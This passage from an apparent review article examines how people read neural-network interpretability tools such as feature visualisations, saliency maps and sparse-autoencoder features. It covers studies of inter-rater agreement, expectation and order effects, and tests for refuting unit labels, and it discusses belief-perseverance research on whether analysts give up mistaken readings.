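Some apparent disagreement between people may be inconsistency within one person. Bai and colleagues also ran an online study in which people saw ten photographs that strongly activated a unit, rated four labels for it from 1 to 5, and then picked the best label. The researchers rejected a response if the label picked as best wasn't among those the same person had rated highest. For the larger of the two networks they tested, this removed 656 of 2,400 responses, or 27%. Many of the rejected responses were probably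 careless, since each paid eight cents. If researchers ask each person only once, they can't tell careless answers like these from real differences of opinion.

### Readers of sparse autoencoder features

All the experiments above tested individual neurons or channels. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly asked people about features from sparse autoencoders, which ought to be easier to agree on.

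*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a study in which its authors and 16 outsiders rated whether individual features and neurons were interpretable. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no", scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, and gave a short explanation for each answer. Features scored higher than neurons. Scores were generally lower in the middle layers, where some features took considerable effort to understand, such as one for the narrow space between two objects.

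These averages show that the groups agreed about which kind of unit makes more sense. They don't measure accuracy or show whether people agreed about any particular feature. One rater could answer "yes" because a feature seems to detect foreheads, and another because it seems to detect fur. Such differences could appear in the raters' explanations but not in the scores.

The authors then labelled about 6,600 features themselves, repeatedly checking and revising one another's interpretations. This is a good way to produce a reliable catalogue, but the final labels can't be used to measure agreement because the process was designed to remove disagreements. It also shows that people revise their readings, at least when colleagues are looking at the same images. A record of how many labels changed, and whether the reason was new evidence or a persuasive colleague, would be useful for studying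 stability.

Two studies from 2026 collected more than ratings. Colin and colleagues used a clicking task, which tests accuracy more directly than a choice between two photographs. They also collected free descriptions, which researchers could compare to measure agreement. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement about the synthetic images themselves by comparing how much readers' descriptions varied, but they had very few readers. Neither study shows whether a person would give the same description again.

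### What agreement implies about stability

People can disagree about a feature visualisation without ever changing their own readings. In a large hypothetical group of analysts, half always label a unit "dog head", 30% always say "fur" and 20% always say "brown". Two analysts picked at random will agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, yet each analyst's own reading is perfectly repeatable. In a second group, each analyst picks one of the three labels at random on every occasion, with the same probabilities. Agreement is again 0.38, but an analyst now repeats their own label only 38% of the time. A study that asks each analyst only once would find the same level of agreement in both groups, so it couldn't show whether individual readings are stable.

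High agreement is more informative. Let pᵢ be the list of probabilities with which analyst i gives each possible label, and let pᵢ·pⱼ be the sum of the products of matching entries in two analysts' lists. This is the probability that the two analysts agree. The probability that analyst i gives the same label twice is pᵢ·pᵢ. Because a sum of squares can't be negative, (pᵢ − pⱼ)·(pᵢ − pⱼ) ≥ 0, and therefore

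pᵢ·pⱼ ≤ (pᵢ·pᵢ + pⱼ·pⱼ) / 2

Averaged over all pairs, analysts can't agree with each other more often than they repeat their own labels. If pairs of analysts give a unit the same label 90% of the time, the average analyst must repeat their own label at least 90% of the time.

This reasoning assumes that each answer is independent of the others and that the probabilities stay the same between occasions. It fails if people change their minds together. A whole laboratory might say "dog head" one year and "fur" the next, after someone finds a photograph that changes their reading. Everyone would agree in both years, even though nobody had repeated their label.

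The measured agreement between readers is too low for this limit to reveal much. The highest kappa in the task with covered photographs, 0.40, corresponds to two people making the same choice on about 70% of trials. Repeatability could then be anywhere from 70% to 100%, and the lower limit would be below 70% for people who saw synthetic images. The descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS don't provide a usable percentage, because a similarity score doesn't measure how often two people made the same claim.

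Agreement is even weaker evidence of whether people would give up a reading. Analysts who all say "dog head" might drop the label after seeing the unit respond to a patch of fur, or they might all keep it. Analysts who chose different labels might be just as unwilling to change them. In these experiments, people saw new evidence about the same unit and answered again only in the repeated trials that Borowski and colleagues added to check consistency.

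## How expectation and order affect readings of saliency maps

A feature visualisation often shows nothing recognisable, but a saliency map lies over an ordinary photograph, so the analyst knows what the picture contains before interpreting the heatmap. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn and the network's answer is "dog", the analyst also knows which part should have mattered. Red over the dog's head then seems to confirm that the network recognises dogs as people do, while red over the grass looks like a mistake.

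Either impression could be wrong. If most of the dogs in the training photographs stood on grass, the network may rely on the grass, and a map that marks it would be accurate. A map that marks the head gives only a location. The network might have used the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or a patch of brown, and the analyst fills in "head" from their own knowledge of dogs. People usually recognise what a heatmap marks more easily than what a synthetic image shows, but they may wrongly assume that the network used it as they would have.

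A reading that follows expectation may still be easy to change. An analyst who had expected a dog's head to matter might drop the reading at once if a colleague covered the head with a grey square and the network still classified the image as "dog" with the same confidence. In most experiments on saliency maps, participants give only one answer about each map, so the results can't show whether their readings persist.

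### Confident misreadings

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested people on saliency maps of networks whose behaviour the researchers had already checked. They printed a one-word caption at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on them, varying how often the caption matched the photograph, from always to only by chance. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If a network still did well, it must have relied on the photograph; if it did badly, it must have relied on the caption.

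Fifty people judged saliency maps from two of these networks. They saw four photographs at a time with their maps, rated how important the photograph and the caption had each been to the network, and said how confident they were. They rated the more important of the two higher only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

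Expectation doesn't explain the results for cabs well. Both networks relied more on the cab than on the caption, as most people would probably expect of an image classifier. Yet people thought the caption mattered more to one network and saw no clear difference for the other. The maps are a likelier cause. The researchers made them by two methods, and whenever the maps from one method led people to the right answer, the maps from the other did not. Nobody answered without maps, so we can't tell from the experiment what people would have assumed beforehand.

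Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found a similar problem on a larger scale, across 19 studies with a total of 950 people. Participants used an explanation of a network's prediction to judge whether the prediction was right. Many of the photographs showed bird species that non-experts find hard to distinguish. The researchers also hid the names of the predicted classes so that participants would have to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

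In one task, participants saw predictions one at a time. Grad-CAM and BagNet explained each prediction with a heatmap, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree matched parts of the photograph to parts of earlier photographs.

| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
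| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

People accepted about 60% of the wrong predictions on average. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is the first percentage divided by the second. Someone who gives a prediction an even chance of being right, then finds its Grad-CAM heatmap of a bird convincing, should raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.52. The highest ratio in the table would raise it to 0.58. All six ratios are below 1.8, and people over-reacted to evidence weaker than that in the experiment by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler. People may therefore gain more confidence from a convincing map than the ratios justify.

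Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the term fits only loosely. Most participants couldn't have named the birds, so they had no opinion to confirm, except perhaps a belief that computers are usually right. The study also had no group without explanations, because such a group would have had no basis for judging. Some of the 60% may reflect a habit of saying yes.

People did better when they could compare maps. In a second task, they saw four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they picked correctly 71% of the time when the network was right and 26% when it was wrong, which is no better than guessing. When asked instead which class the network had chosen, they were right 69% of the time for its correct predictions and 54% for its mistakes. They could often tell which class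 the network had chosen without being able to tell whether it was right, which is encouraging for analysts because a reading is a claim about the network.

Participants' confidence was almost uncorrelated with how well a map covered the object in the photograph, which suggests that they did not trust maps for covering the object they recognised. The researchers also told some participants the true class of each ImageNet photograph, which should strengthen any expectation about where the map would fall. When the network had been right, these participants did slightly worse in the second task than those who were not told, scoring 49% against 51% with Grad-CAM and 35% against 38% with BagNet. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that the class names led people to favour maps that outlined the named object. With about 50 people in each group, differences this small could easily be chance.

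### What people mention after seeing a map

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked people to put their readings into words, which none of the tasks above did. They recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs and learned how the network had classified them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for those 12, but nobody saw one for the photograph in question. Participants also listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to.

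Two of the researchers sorted these features into parts of the animal or things close to it, such as ears, legs, outline or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour or blur. On average, the first kind made up 83.9% of the features named by people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% of those named by people who had not. For horses, those who had seen heatmaps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often and the background less often.

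People who saw heatmaps listed different features from people who didn't, so their readings were at least partly open to evidence and not just lists of what they expected to matter. It is less clear whether the maps improved their readings, because the researchers had no independent measure of which features the network used. People with heatmaps predicted the network's answers slightly better (60.7% compared with 55.1%, p = 0.045) but were no more confident. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may distract people from properties such as overall contrast, which heatmaps can't highlight because these properties don't belong to any one part of the image.

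The influence of expectation is easier to see in participants' predictions. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, although it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Their predictions were 79% accurate when the network was right and less than 50% accurate when it was wrong. They probably assumed that the network would detect an animal wherever they saw one. The examples should have discouraged this assumption, because the network had been wrong on half of them.

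Using objects that nobody has seen before deals with expectation more thoroughly. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, invented two animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, that differ in leg position. They arranged the training images so that colour also helped to distinguish the animals, then measured how much the network relied on each attribute by changing one at a time. Changing the leg position altered its classification in 41.7% of cases, and changing the colour did so in 7.1%.

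In Sixt and colleagues' main study, 240 people judged which attributes mattered to the network. Neither of the two advanced explanation methods did better overall than a simple grid of images sorted by the network's output. In an earlier study, 50 people struggled to find both hidden biases with the grid alone. Neither study tested saliency maps, but the results suggest that people can misjudge what matters to a network even when they have no long-held beliefs about the objects in the pictures.

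### Expectation without persistence

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 30% a harm and 70% no effect, with some overlap because one study could report all three. The review includes the experiments by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, Kim, Meister and colleagues, and Alqaraawi and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for them, but it reports similar errors in other studies. People tend to infer that a network is right when its map highlights an informative area. They also tend to assume that highlighted features matter if the network classified the image correctly and don't matter if it made a mistake. In one study, maps led medical experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

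The review also contains evidence that maps can correct an expectation. When people had to judge the network, maps usually helped them more with its wrong answers than with its correct ones. One proposed explanation is that maps help people realise that a network can fail on an image they find easy. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias, such as reliance on something in the background. An analyst who expects the network to rely on the dog has good reason to reconsider if the heatmap highlights the lawn in picture after picture, and these results suggest that many people would revise their expectation.

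There is less evidence about whether first readings persist. The nearest case in Müller's review comes from interviews with AI developers, who sometimes found an apparent problem in a few examples and then stopped looking for others. They didn't test their first reading against new evidence, so they might have changed their minds if someone had shown them more examples. Bauer et al. (2023), in *The Impact of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Users Information Processing*, report that people adjust their understanding selectively after seeing explanations, so misconceptions can persist and even accumulate. This is closer to evidence of persistence, but the explanations were not heatmaps.

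The HIVE studies included one small test of whether people revise a judgement. Participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.7 after the introduction, 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after learning their score. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse. The final drop was small but in the right direction. However, participants were rating their own understanding, and the researchers didn't ask them to look at any of the maps again.

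### Early successes and failures

Experiments on order test revision more directly. Two people see the same successes and failures of a system, but one sees most of the failures first and the other sees them last. If both give every example equal weight, they should end with the same opinion. A recency effect means that later examples count for more. A primacy effect means that earlier ones do, much as early guesses about blurred pictures interfere with later recognition. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, argue that the timing of errors is crucial because users form impressions before they understand a system properly.

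Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, found a primacy effect. Participants used a program that recognises activities in cooking videos to check whether people had followed a set of kitchen rules. Some rules involved activities that the program recognised well, and others involved ones it recognised badly. Participants who began with its strengths later relied on it too much and made more errors as a result, although they also understood its strengths better. Those who began with its weaknesses underestimated it.

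Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found no significant effect of this kind on people's trust at the end of the study. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone saw 18 errors in total, but the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the rounds for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest. Participants noticed the difference when asked how the system had changed. Having to correct the boxes did lower trust, perhaps because the work made errors more memorable.

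Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tried to settle the question with 713 people and a harder task. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed which region had led a (fictitious) classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The researchers measured agreement as the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered.

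In the first experiment, 359 people viewed 40 photographs in a single session. The boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed constant for a third. Order affected agreement only for misplaced boxes on difficult photographs, where the overlap was 19% for people who had seen the classifier do badly at first and 24% for the other two groups. Answers to a questionnaire about trust and perceived accuracy did not differ between the groups.

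Pesenti and colleagues interpret the gap of five percentage points as a small primacy effect, in which early errors made people more cautious. But the group with rising accuracy saw 12 of its 16 misplaced boxes in the first half of the session, while the group with falling accuracy saw only four. People may have accepted more bad boxes later on because they were tired, whatever they thought of the classifier.

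The second experiment avoided this problem. The other 354 people completed two sessions, and the second was identical for everyone. In the first session, the boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and participants' agreement was 42%, 57% and 70% respectively. The researchers then told participants that they had updated the classifier. In the second session, agreement was 63%, 62% and 61%, and what people had seen in the first session had no significant effect on it. The first session did slightly affect how accurately they placed the boxes, though the researchers say this could be noise.

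### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people did | Main measure | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos | Chose what to inspect and could not correct the program | Errors from relying on the program | Early successes led to over-reliance |
| Clear faces, three rounds | Judged every box, and some people corrected them | Trust questionnaire | None on trust |
| Blurred faces, one session | Confirmed or moved every box | Overlap with the classifier's box | Small, on difficult photographs only |
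| Blurred faces, two sessions | Confirmed or moved every box, and heard of an update | Overlap with the classifier's box | None on agreement |

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different measures. In the single-session experiment with blurred faces, the groups behaved slightly differently but gave almost identical questionnaire answers. A questionnaire can therefore miss an order effect, and Honeycutt and colleagues might have found one if they had measured reliance.

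A more important difference is probably how easily people could check the system. People can see whether a box surrounds a clear face, so they hardly need an opinion about the system to judge the next box. Checking a video takes longer, and a blurred face may leave doubt, so people have more reason to rely on their impression of the system. This fits the finding that order mattered only for difficult photographs. Participants in the cooking experiment also chose what to inspect, so someone with a good first impression could check less and miss the errors that would have changed that impression. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

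Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they were told that the classifier had been updated. That is sensible, because an old version's performance is weak evidence about a new one's. An analyst who reads a hundred heatmaps from the same fixed network has no such reason to start afresh, so we can infer little about such analysts from the lack of an effect between sessions.

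### Correcting a box and reading a heatmap

The experiments with faces imitate explanatory interactive learning, in which users correct a network's explanations and researchers retrain it with the corrections. Users in that setting judge an explanation by what they think ought to matter, so they should move a box that lies beside the face. An analyst reading a heatmap is instead trying to find out what did matter to the network. A heatmap that falls beside the face may be the most useful one in the set, but expectation can lead the analyst to misread it by mentally moving it onto the face.

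The tasks also produce different kinds of answer. A participant who moves 40 boxes makes 40 separate decisions and never has to make a general claim, such as "this network finds faces by their eyes". Participants do form an overall impression of how reliable the system is, as an analyst forms an impression of a network from a series of examples, and order might affect both impressions. But people can change how much they trust a system without changing their reading of how it works.

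Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, showed people textbook passages that a program had classified as history or computer science, with the five words that had contributed most to its answer highlighted. In one respect, this experiment is closer to reading heatmaps. Like a heatmap's coloured regions, the highlighted words are supposed to show what mattered to the program, but nobody can tell at a glance whether they do.

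The program was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds, but 144 online participants thought it became more accurate. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 94 students and balanced the order of the passages, accuracy estimates again rose between the first and third rounds. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant by the end. In a test with face boxes, also held at 80% accuracy, 107 people thought the system became less accurate. These changes appeared whether or not participants believed the system was learning from them.

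Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference lies in how subjective the task is. A misplaced face box is plainly wrong, and people remember such errors as they accumulate. Which five words to choose is partly a matter of opinion, so people may gradually accept the program's choices. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of examples in each round, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, and if it applies to heatmaps, an analyst who works through a long series may find the later heatmaps more sensible than the early ones through familiarity alone, with no change in the network.

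## What can overturn a reading, and whether people then give it up

An analyst who comes to like a network's heatmaps through familiarity has learned nothing new about the network. To find out whether a reading is right, the analyst needs a test that the reading could fail. Researchers have devised several such tests for the labels people and programs give to units, and a label can pass one and fail another. Much less is known about what analysts do after a label fails. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which psychologists told students that the evidence for a belief was made up, and analysts may not behave like those students.

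### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to make claims that an experiment could refute, and they rewrite one claim several times to show how. The first version is that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because it is unclear what a network without that foundation would be like. The next version predicts only that such neurons exist. It could turn out false, but finding some wouldn't show that the network needs them. A better version predicts that removing them will make the network less accurate.

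Removing neurons tests a reading most strongly when researchers first work out which errors each competing claim predicts. If a network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, removing them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If it relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing a combination that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

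An analyst can make the reading "this unit detects dog heads" easier to test by stating a more specific claim. "The unit has something to do with dogs" is so vague that it could hardly be false. "Photographs of dog heads activate the unit strongly" could be false, but it would also be true of a unit that responds to fur. "A smooth plastic dog's head activates the unit more than a fur coat does" is much better, because anyone who reads the unit as a fur detector would predict the opposite.

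Leavitt and Morcos also repeat an example from Huszár that shows why a reading can't be tested against the same picture that suggested it. Suppose a unit responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. A method that searches for the input the unit responds to most strongly might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. An analyst who read the unit as a detector of grey squares would find the mistake only by showing the unit other images.

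Evidence can also weaken the case for a reading without showing that the reading is false. Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Leavitt and Morcos describe, replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones and regenerated the saliency maps. Many methods gave nearly the same maps as before, and their output often resembled that of a simple edge detector. Someone who had used one of these maps to conclude that a network relies on a cat's ears has lost their evidence, although the network may still rely on the ears. A failed prediction, by contrast, gives the analyst a reason to believe something else.

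### Testing a label with new photographs

The most direct test of a label is to collect new photographs of what it names and see whether they activate the unit. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* for the units in a late layer of a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, including kitchens, highways and bathrooms.

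A program proposed a label for each unit. It took the images that produced at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation and those that produced no more than 20%, then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for one that fitted the first set but not the second. For one unit, the best match was "cross walk". The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images found for it activated the unit above 80% of its maximum.

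By their count, 165 of the 186 crosswalk images (88.7%) did so, and 28.9% of the images they had retrieved for other labels did too.

The 88.7% figure supports the claim that crosswalks activate the unit. The label could have failed this test, as others did. Only 16.0% of the images for the label "dishcloth, toaster" activated its unit, compared with 39.1% of the other images, so an analyst who had proposed that label should withdraw it.

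The 28.9% refutes a stronger reading, that the unit responds only to crosswalks. It also limits what anyone can conclude from seeing the unit activate. Suppose that one photograph in 20 shows a crosswalk (the real proportion depends on the collection). If the two percentages hold for that collection, then

P(crosswalk | unit active) = (0.05 × 0.887) / (0.05 × 0.887 + 0.95 × 0.289) ≈ 0.14

About 86% of the photographs that activate this "crosswalk" unit would show no crosswalk.

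Even together, the two figures don't show that the unit responds to crosswalks rather than to something that usually appears with them. Photographs of crosswalks nearly always include a road. Some of the other images that activated the unit came from searches for "central reservation", "road, car" and "fire hydrant", and Dalal and colleagues suspect that other parts of a road had triggered it. If the unit responds to roads in general, crosswalk images should still activate it most of the time, so the 88.7% barely distinguishes the two readings. The 28.9% doesn't help much either, because it averages over images of teapots, skyscrapers and roads. The most useful figure would be the percentage of images of roads without crosswalks that activate the unit.

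The rule for confirming a label ignores the second percentage altogether, which lets some poor labels through:

| Label | Its own images that activated the unit | Other images that activated the unit | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace, coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 5.4 | Confirmed |
| Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 3.1 | Confirmed |
| Building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 1.2 | Confirmed |
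| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 1.1 | Confirmed |
| Plank, casserole | 3.8% | 3.9% | 1.0 | Rejected |
| Dishcloth, toaster | 16.0% | 39.1% | 0.4 | Rejected |

The unit labelled "building" responds to a slightly higher percentage of images matching its label than the "crosswalk" unit does, but it also responds to most other images. Dalal and colleagues detected this problem in a second check with further images, where the unit's activations for buildings did not differ significantly from its activations for everything else (p = 0.0995).

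The published figures are also inconsistent. In the second check, 91.5% of 47 crosswalk images reportedly took the unit above its threshold of 8.72, yet the median activation for those images is 4.13. The percentages probably count every image that activated the unit at all. For all 20 confirmed labels, the median activation for other images is zero exactly when the reported percentage for those images is below 50, as this explanation predicts. If the first check used the same count, "confirmed" means only that most of a label's images produced some activation. Comparing the two percentages would still be informative, but the test would be much easier to pass than the stated threshold implies.

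The outcome also depends on where the test images come from. Most of the crosswalk images that failed to activate the unit were computer-generated, unlike the photographs used in training. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports a more serious version of this problem in a language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple theme, but the theme changed when the researchers took the sentences from another dataset. They attributed this partly to each dataset covering only a narrow range of possible sentences. An analyst with one dataset could have formed a clear reading and confirmed it on more sentences from the same source. This doesn't show how often the same thing happens in image networks, but collections of photographs are narrow too, and it is fairly easy to test a label on several of them.

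### Generating the test images

Researchers can also generate images for the test instead of searching for them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this. It first selects units that respond far more strongly to a few images than to a typical one, and takes the 20 images that activate each unit most. It then crops these images to the regions that excited the unit, groups the crops and proposes labels for each group. To verify a label, it gives the words to an image generator and counts how many of the resulting pictures activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do.

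One unit received two labels this way, both based on images that activated it strongly. Pictures generated from "curly dense coat" passed the threshold 98% of the time, while those from "small round beards" passed it 26% of the time. Ji and colleagues conclude that the beard label may be wrong.

That seems right, but 26% is still far above the 1% expected of an ordinary photograph. Perhaps many of the generated beards were curly, or perhaps generated pictures excite this unit more than photographs do, regardless of what they show. Generated pictures with unrelated labels would help decide between these explanations, much as the images for other labels do in the crosswalk test.

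This method can refute a label whose subject merely happened to appear in the photographs that activated the unit most strongly, but not a label that is too narrow, because it doesn't check what else activates the unit. The label "curly dense coat" would pass even if the unit responded to any curly texture, including rugs and moss. The image generator may also add things that the label leaves out. A picture generated from the label "dog's head" will almost certainly include fur, so that label could pass for a unit that responds to fur.

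Ji and colleagues report that on one network their labels passed the threshold 86% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best older method. The comparison favours their method because it discards labels that score below the initial average and recalculates the average from the rest. Without this verification step, the average was 73%. Generated images also work less well for unusual subjects. For a network trained on satellite images, the average was 75%, probably because the generated pictures looked little like views from above.

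### Changing the feature instead of the image

In steering, the researcher sets a feature and observes the effect, rather than showing the network an image and measuring the feature. In their comparison of labels, Ferrando and colleagues added the feature's direction to the activations for a blank image and asked the language model connected to the network for a description. The blank image contains no bird, so if the label from photographs mentions a bird and the label from steering doesn't, the bird may have been incidental to the photographs.

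A disagreement like this is a reason to doubt the photographic label, but it doesn't show which description is right. Steering was the less reliable method on most measures. In one test, an image generator drew pictures from each description, and the researchers measured how often these pictures activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For one network, this happened 67.5% of the time with descriptions from steering and 79.1% of the time with descriptions from photographs with heatmaps. The rate rose to 83.8% when the language model had both kinds of evidence.

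The combination helped much less in the worst cases. With only photographs and heatmaps, the language model gave animal labels to 125 features that steering linked to the background, and adding the steering signal reduced the number only to 116. The model was not revising an earlier label, but the result suggests that good new evidence may have little effect while the misleading pictures are still in view, and the same could be true of people.

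Gu and colleagues turn the altered activations back into images so that an analyst can see what changes. The photographs that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, so the feature could have concerned the tail's colour, its position or the fact that the bird was flying. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail turned a brighter white, which counts against the readings about position and flight.

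However, the method is more useful for generating hypotheses than for refuting them, because the measured activation doesn't always move in the intended direction. It did so 64.4% of the time for features that describe small patches of an image and 87.0% of the time for features that summarise a whole image. If an analyst expects a tail to turn white and it doesn't, either the reading or the reconstruction could be wrong.

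All these tests concern what a unit responds to or represents. To learn about a unit's role, Ji and colleagues removed one that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and the network's accuracy fell mostly on cats and their relatives. Leavitt and Morcos caution that, because the network learned its task with the unit present, removing the unit afterwards can't show whether the network needed to learn that unit.

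### Landscapes without deserts

Some analysts have reported changing their own readings. The critics who call feature visualisations "technical metapictures" visualised the sunglasses unit in a network trained on ImageNet. They saw pieces of sunglasses mixed with parts of bodies and, more surprisingly, what they took for desert landscapes reflected in the lenses.

The critics then looked at the photographs of sunglasses in the training data. Many were close-ups in which the lenses reflected the photographer or the surrounding scenery. This explained the landscapes, so the critics kept that part of the reading. They decided they had imagined the deserts and withdrew that part.

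The evidence supported the general part of the reading but not the specific part, and the critics changed only the specific part, which is roughly how an analyst should respond. They may still see a desert in the picture, but they no longer claim that this is evidence about the network. The training photographs, though, are indirect evidence about the unit. A direct test would compare its activation for sunglasses reflecting a desert with its activation for sunglasses reflecting a beach.

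The desert reading was also easy to give up. The critics wanted to show that the dataset favours a certain style of photograph, and they could still use the landscapes to show this without the deserts. If they had withdrawn the landscapes, they would have lost an example. Analysts can report only the mistakes they notice, so published corrections, including the change from dog heads to fur for unit 143, don't show how many wrong readings people keep.

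### Impressions that outlast the evidence

Psychologists have studied persistence more systematically by giving people false evidence and then taking it back. In two experiments reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975), 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, a task unfamiliar to them. The researchers told them they had done well or badly, but had chosen this feedback at random beforehand.

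The experimenters then debriefed the participants by explaining the deception, which should have made the feedback worthless. Yet people who had "succeeded" still thought they were better at the task than people who had "failed", and still expected better results in future. In the second experiment, observers who watched the task and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of the participants' abilities.

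Ross and colleagues also tried a longer debriefing, in which they discussed how impressions can persist after the evidence for them has gone. This generally removed people's false impressions of themselves. It would be easy to tell analysts the same thing, but the benefit may not carry over, because analysts, like the observers, form impressions of something other than themselves.

Greenspan and Loftus (2022) point out that researchers have done little to establish whether debriefing fully removes the effects of deception. In one memory experiment, 373 people watched a video, and some of them then received false information about it. When interviewed about a week later, some people still endorsed the false information despite a debriefing. Keeping a theory is different from misremembering a video, but in both cases a correction may not fully undo the effects of false information.

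### What writing an explanation does

The firefighter experiments are closer to the analyst's situation because they concerned a general theory rather than someone's ability. In the first experiment, every student who read the case studies also wrote an explanation of the pattern. Anderson and colleagues suspected that writing the explanation had made the theory harder to give up, so in the second experiment they varied whether students wrote one.

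Sixty students read the case studies, half of them a version that favoured risk-taking and half a version that favoured caution. Within each half, ten students explained the pattern in writing and then learned that the cases were fictitious, ten learned this without writing anything, and the last ten did neither. All sixty then gave their own opinions by estimating how often good and bad firefighters would make risky choices on the original test and on five new questions, and by predicting the success of four new trainees.

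The table shows the average for students who had read that risk-taking is better minus the average for those who had read that caution is better. If the debriefing had worked completely, the last two columns would be close to zero.

| Measure | Not debriefed, no explanation | Debriefed after explaining | Debriefed, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test (percentage points) | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
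| New questions (percentage points) | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| New trainees (scored from −4 to 4) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Debriefing reduced the difference on every measure but didn't remove it. The difference remained larger among students who had written an explanation, significantly so for the three measures combined but not for the original test on its own. Among students who hadn't written one, the theory had almost no effect on predictions about new trainees after debriefing.

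All the students who wrote explanations were debriefed, so the experiment cannot rule out that writing strengthened the belief from the start without making it more resistant to correction. Either way, the students who had explained the pattern ended up further from where they should have been.

The content of the explanation may also matter. In the first experiment, some students gave a general reason, such as that a good firefighter must run risks to save people from a burning building, or that a rash one endangers everybody. Others only restated what the two firefighters had chosen. Students who gave a general reason held on to the theory more strongly. The second experiment showed the same tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant.

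Anderson and colleagues argue that a general reason soon stops depending on the cases that prompted it. Burning buildings are dangerous whether or not the two firefighters existed, so the reason seems as good after the debriefing as before. Some students found their own theory so obvious that they worried about the other half of the experiment, where students had come to believe the opposite. One who had read that risk-taking is better told the researchers it would be "impossible to convince anybody" that it is worse.

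Daniel Wegner and colleagues proposed a rival account in 1985. They told people in advance that the feedback they would get was false, but it still influenced their judgements. People who know beforehand that a result is false have little reason to explain it, so a persistent explanation can't easily account for this influence. Wegner and colleagues suggested that people have to think of a claim to understand that it is false, and that this thought can affect their judgement even though they accept the denial.

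Both accounts could be partly right. Students in the firefighter experiment held on to the theory to some extent even without writing an explanation, as Wegner's account would predict, but they may have explained the pattern to themselves. The two accounts lead to different advice for analysts. If explanations are to blame, an analyst should test a label before working out why the network would need such a unit. If denial is the problem, printing "this image may be misleading" above every feature visualisation won't be enough, because analysts can accept the warning and still be influenced by the picture.

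### From students to analysts

Like the students, analysts write explanations. Someone who labels a unit "dog head" may add that the network needs it to distinguish dogs from wolves. If the picture turns out to belong to another unit, that reason will sound just as convincing, because a network trained to recognise dogs may well contain units for dog heads, whether or not this unit is one of them. But an analyst who writes only that "the nine strongest photographs show dogs" has restated the evidence, as the less persistent students did.

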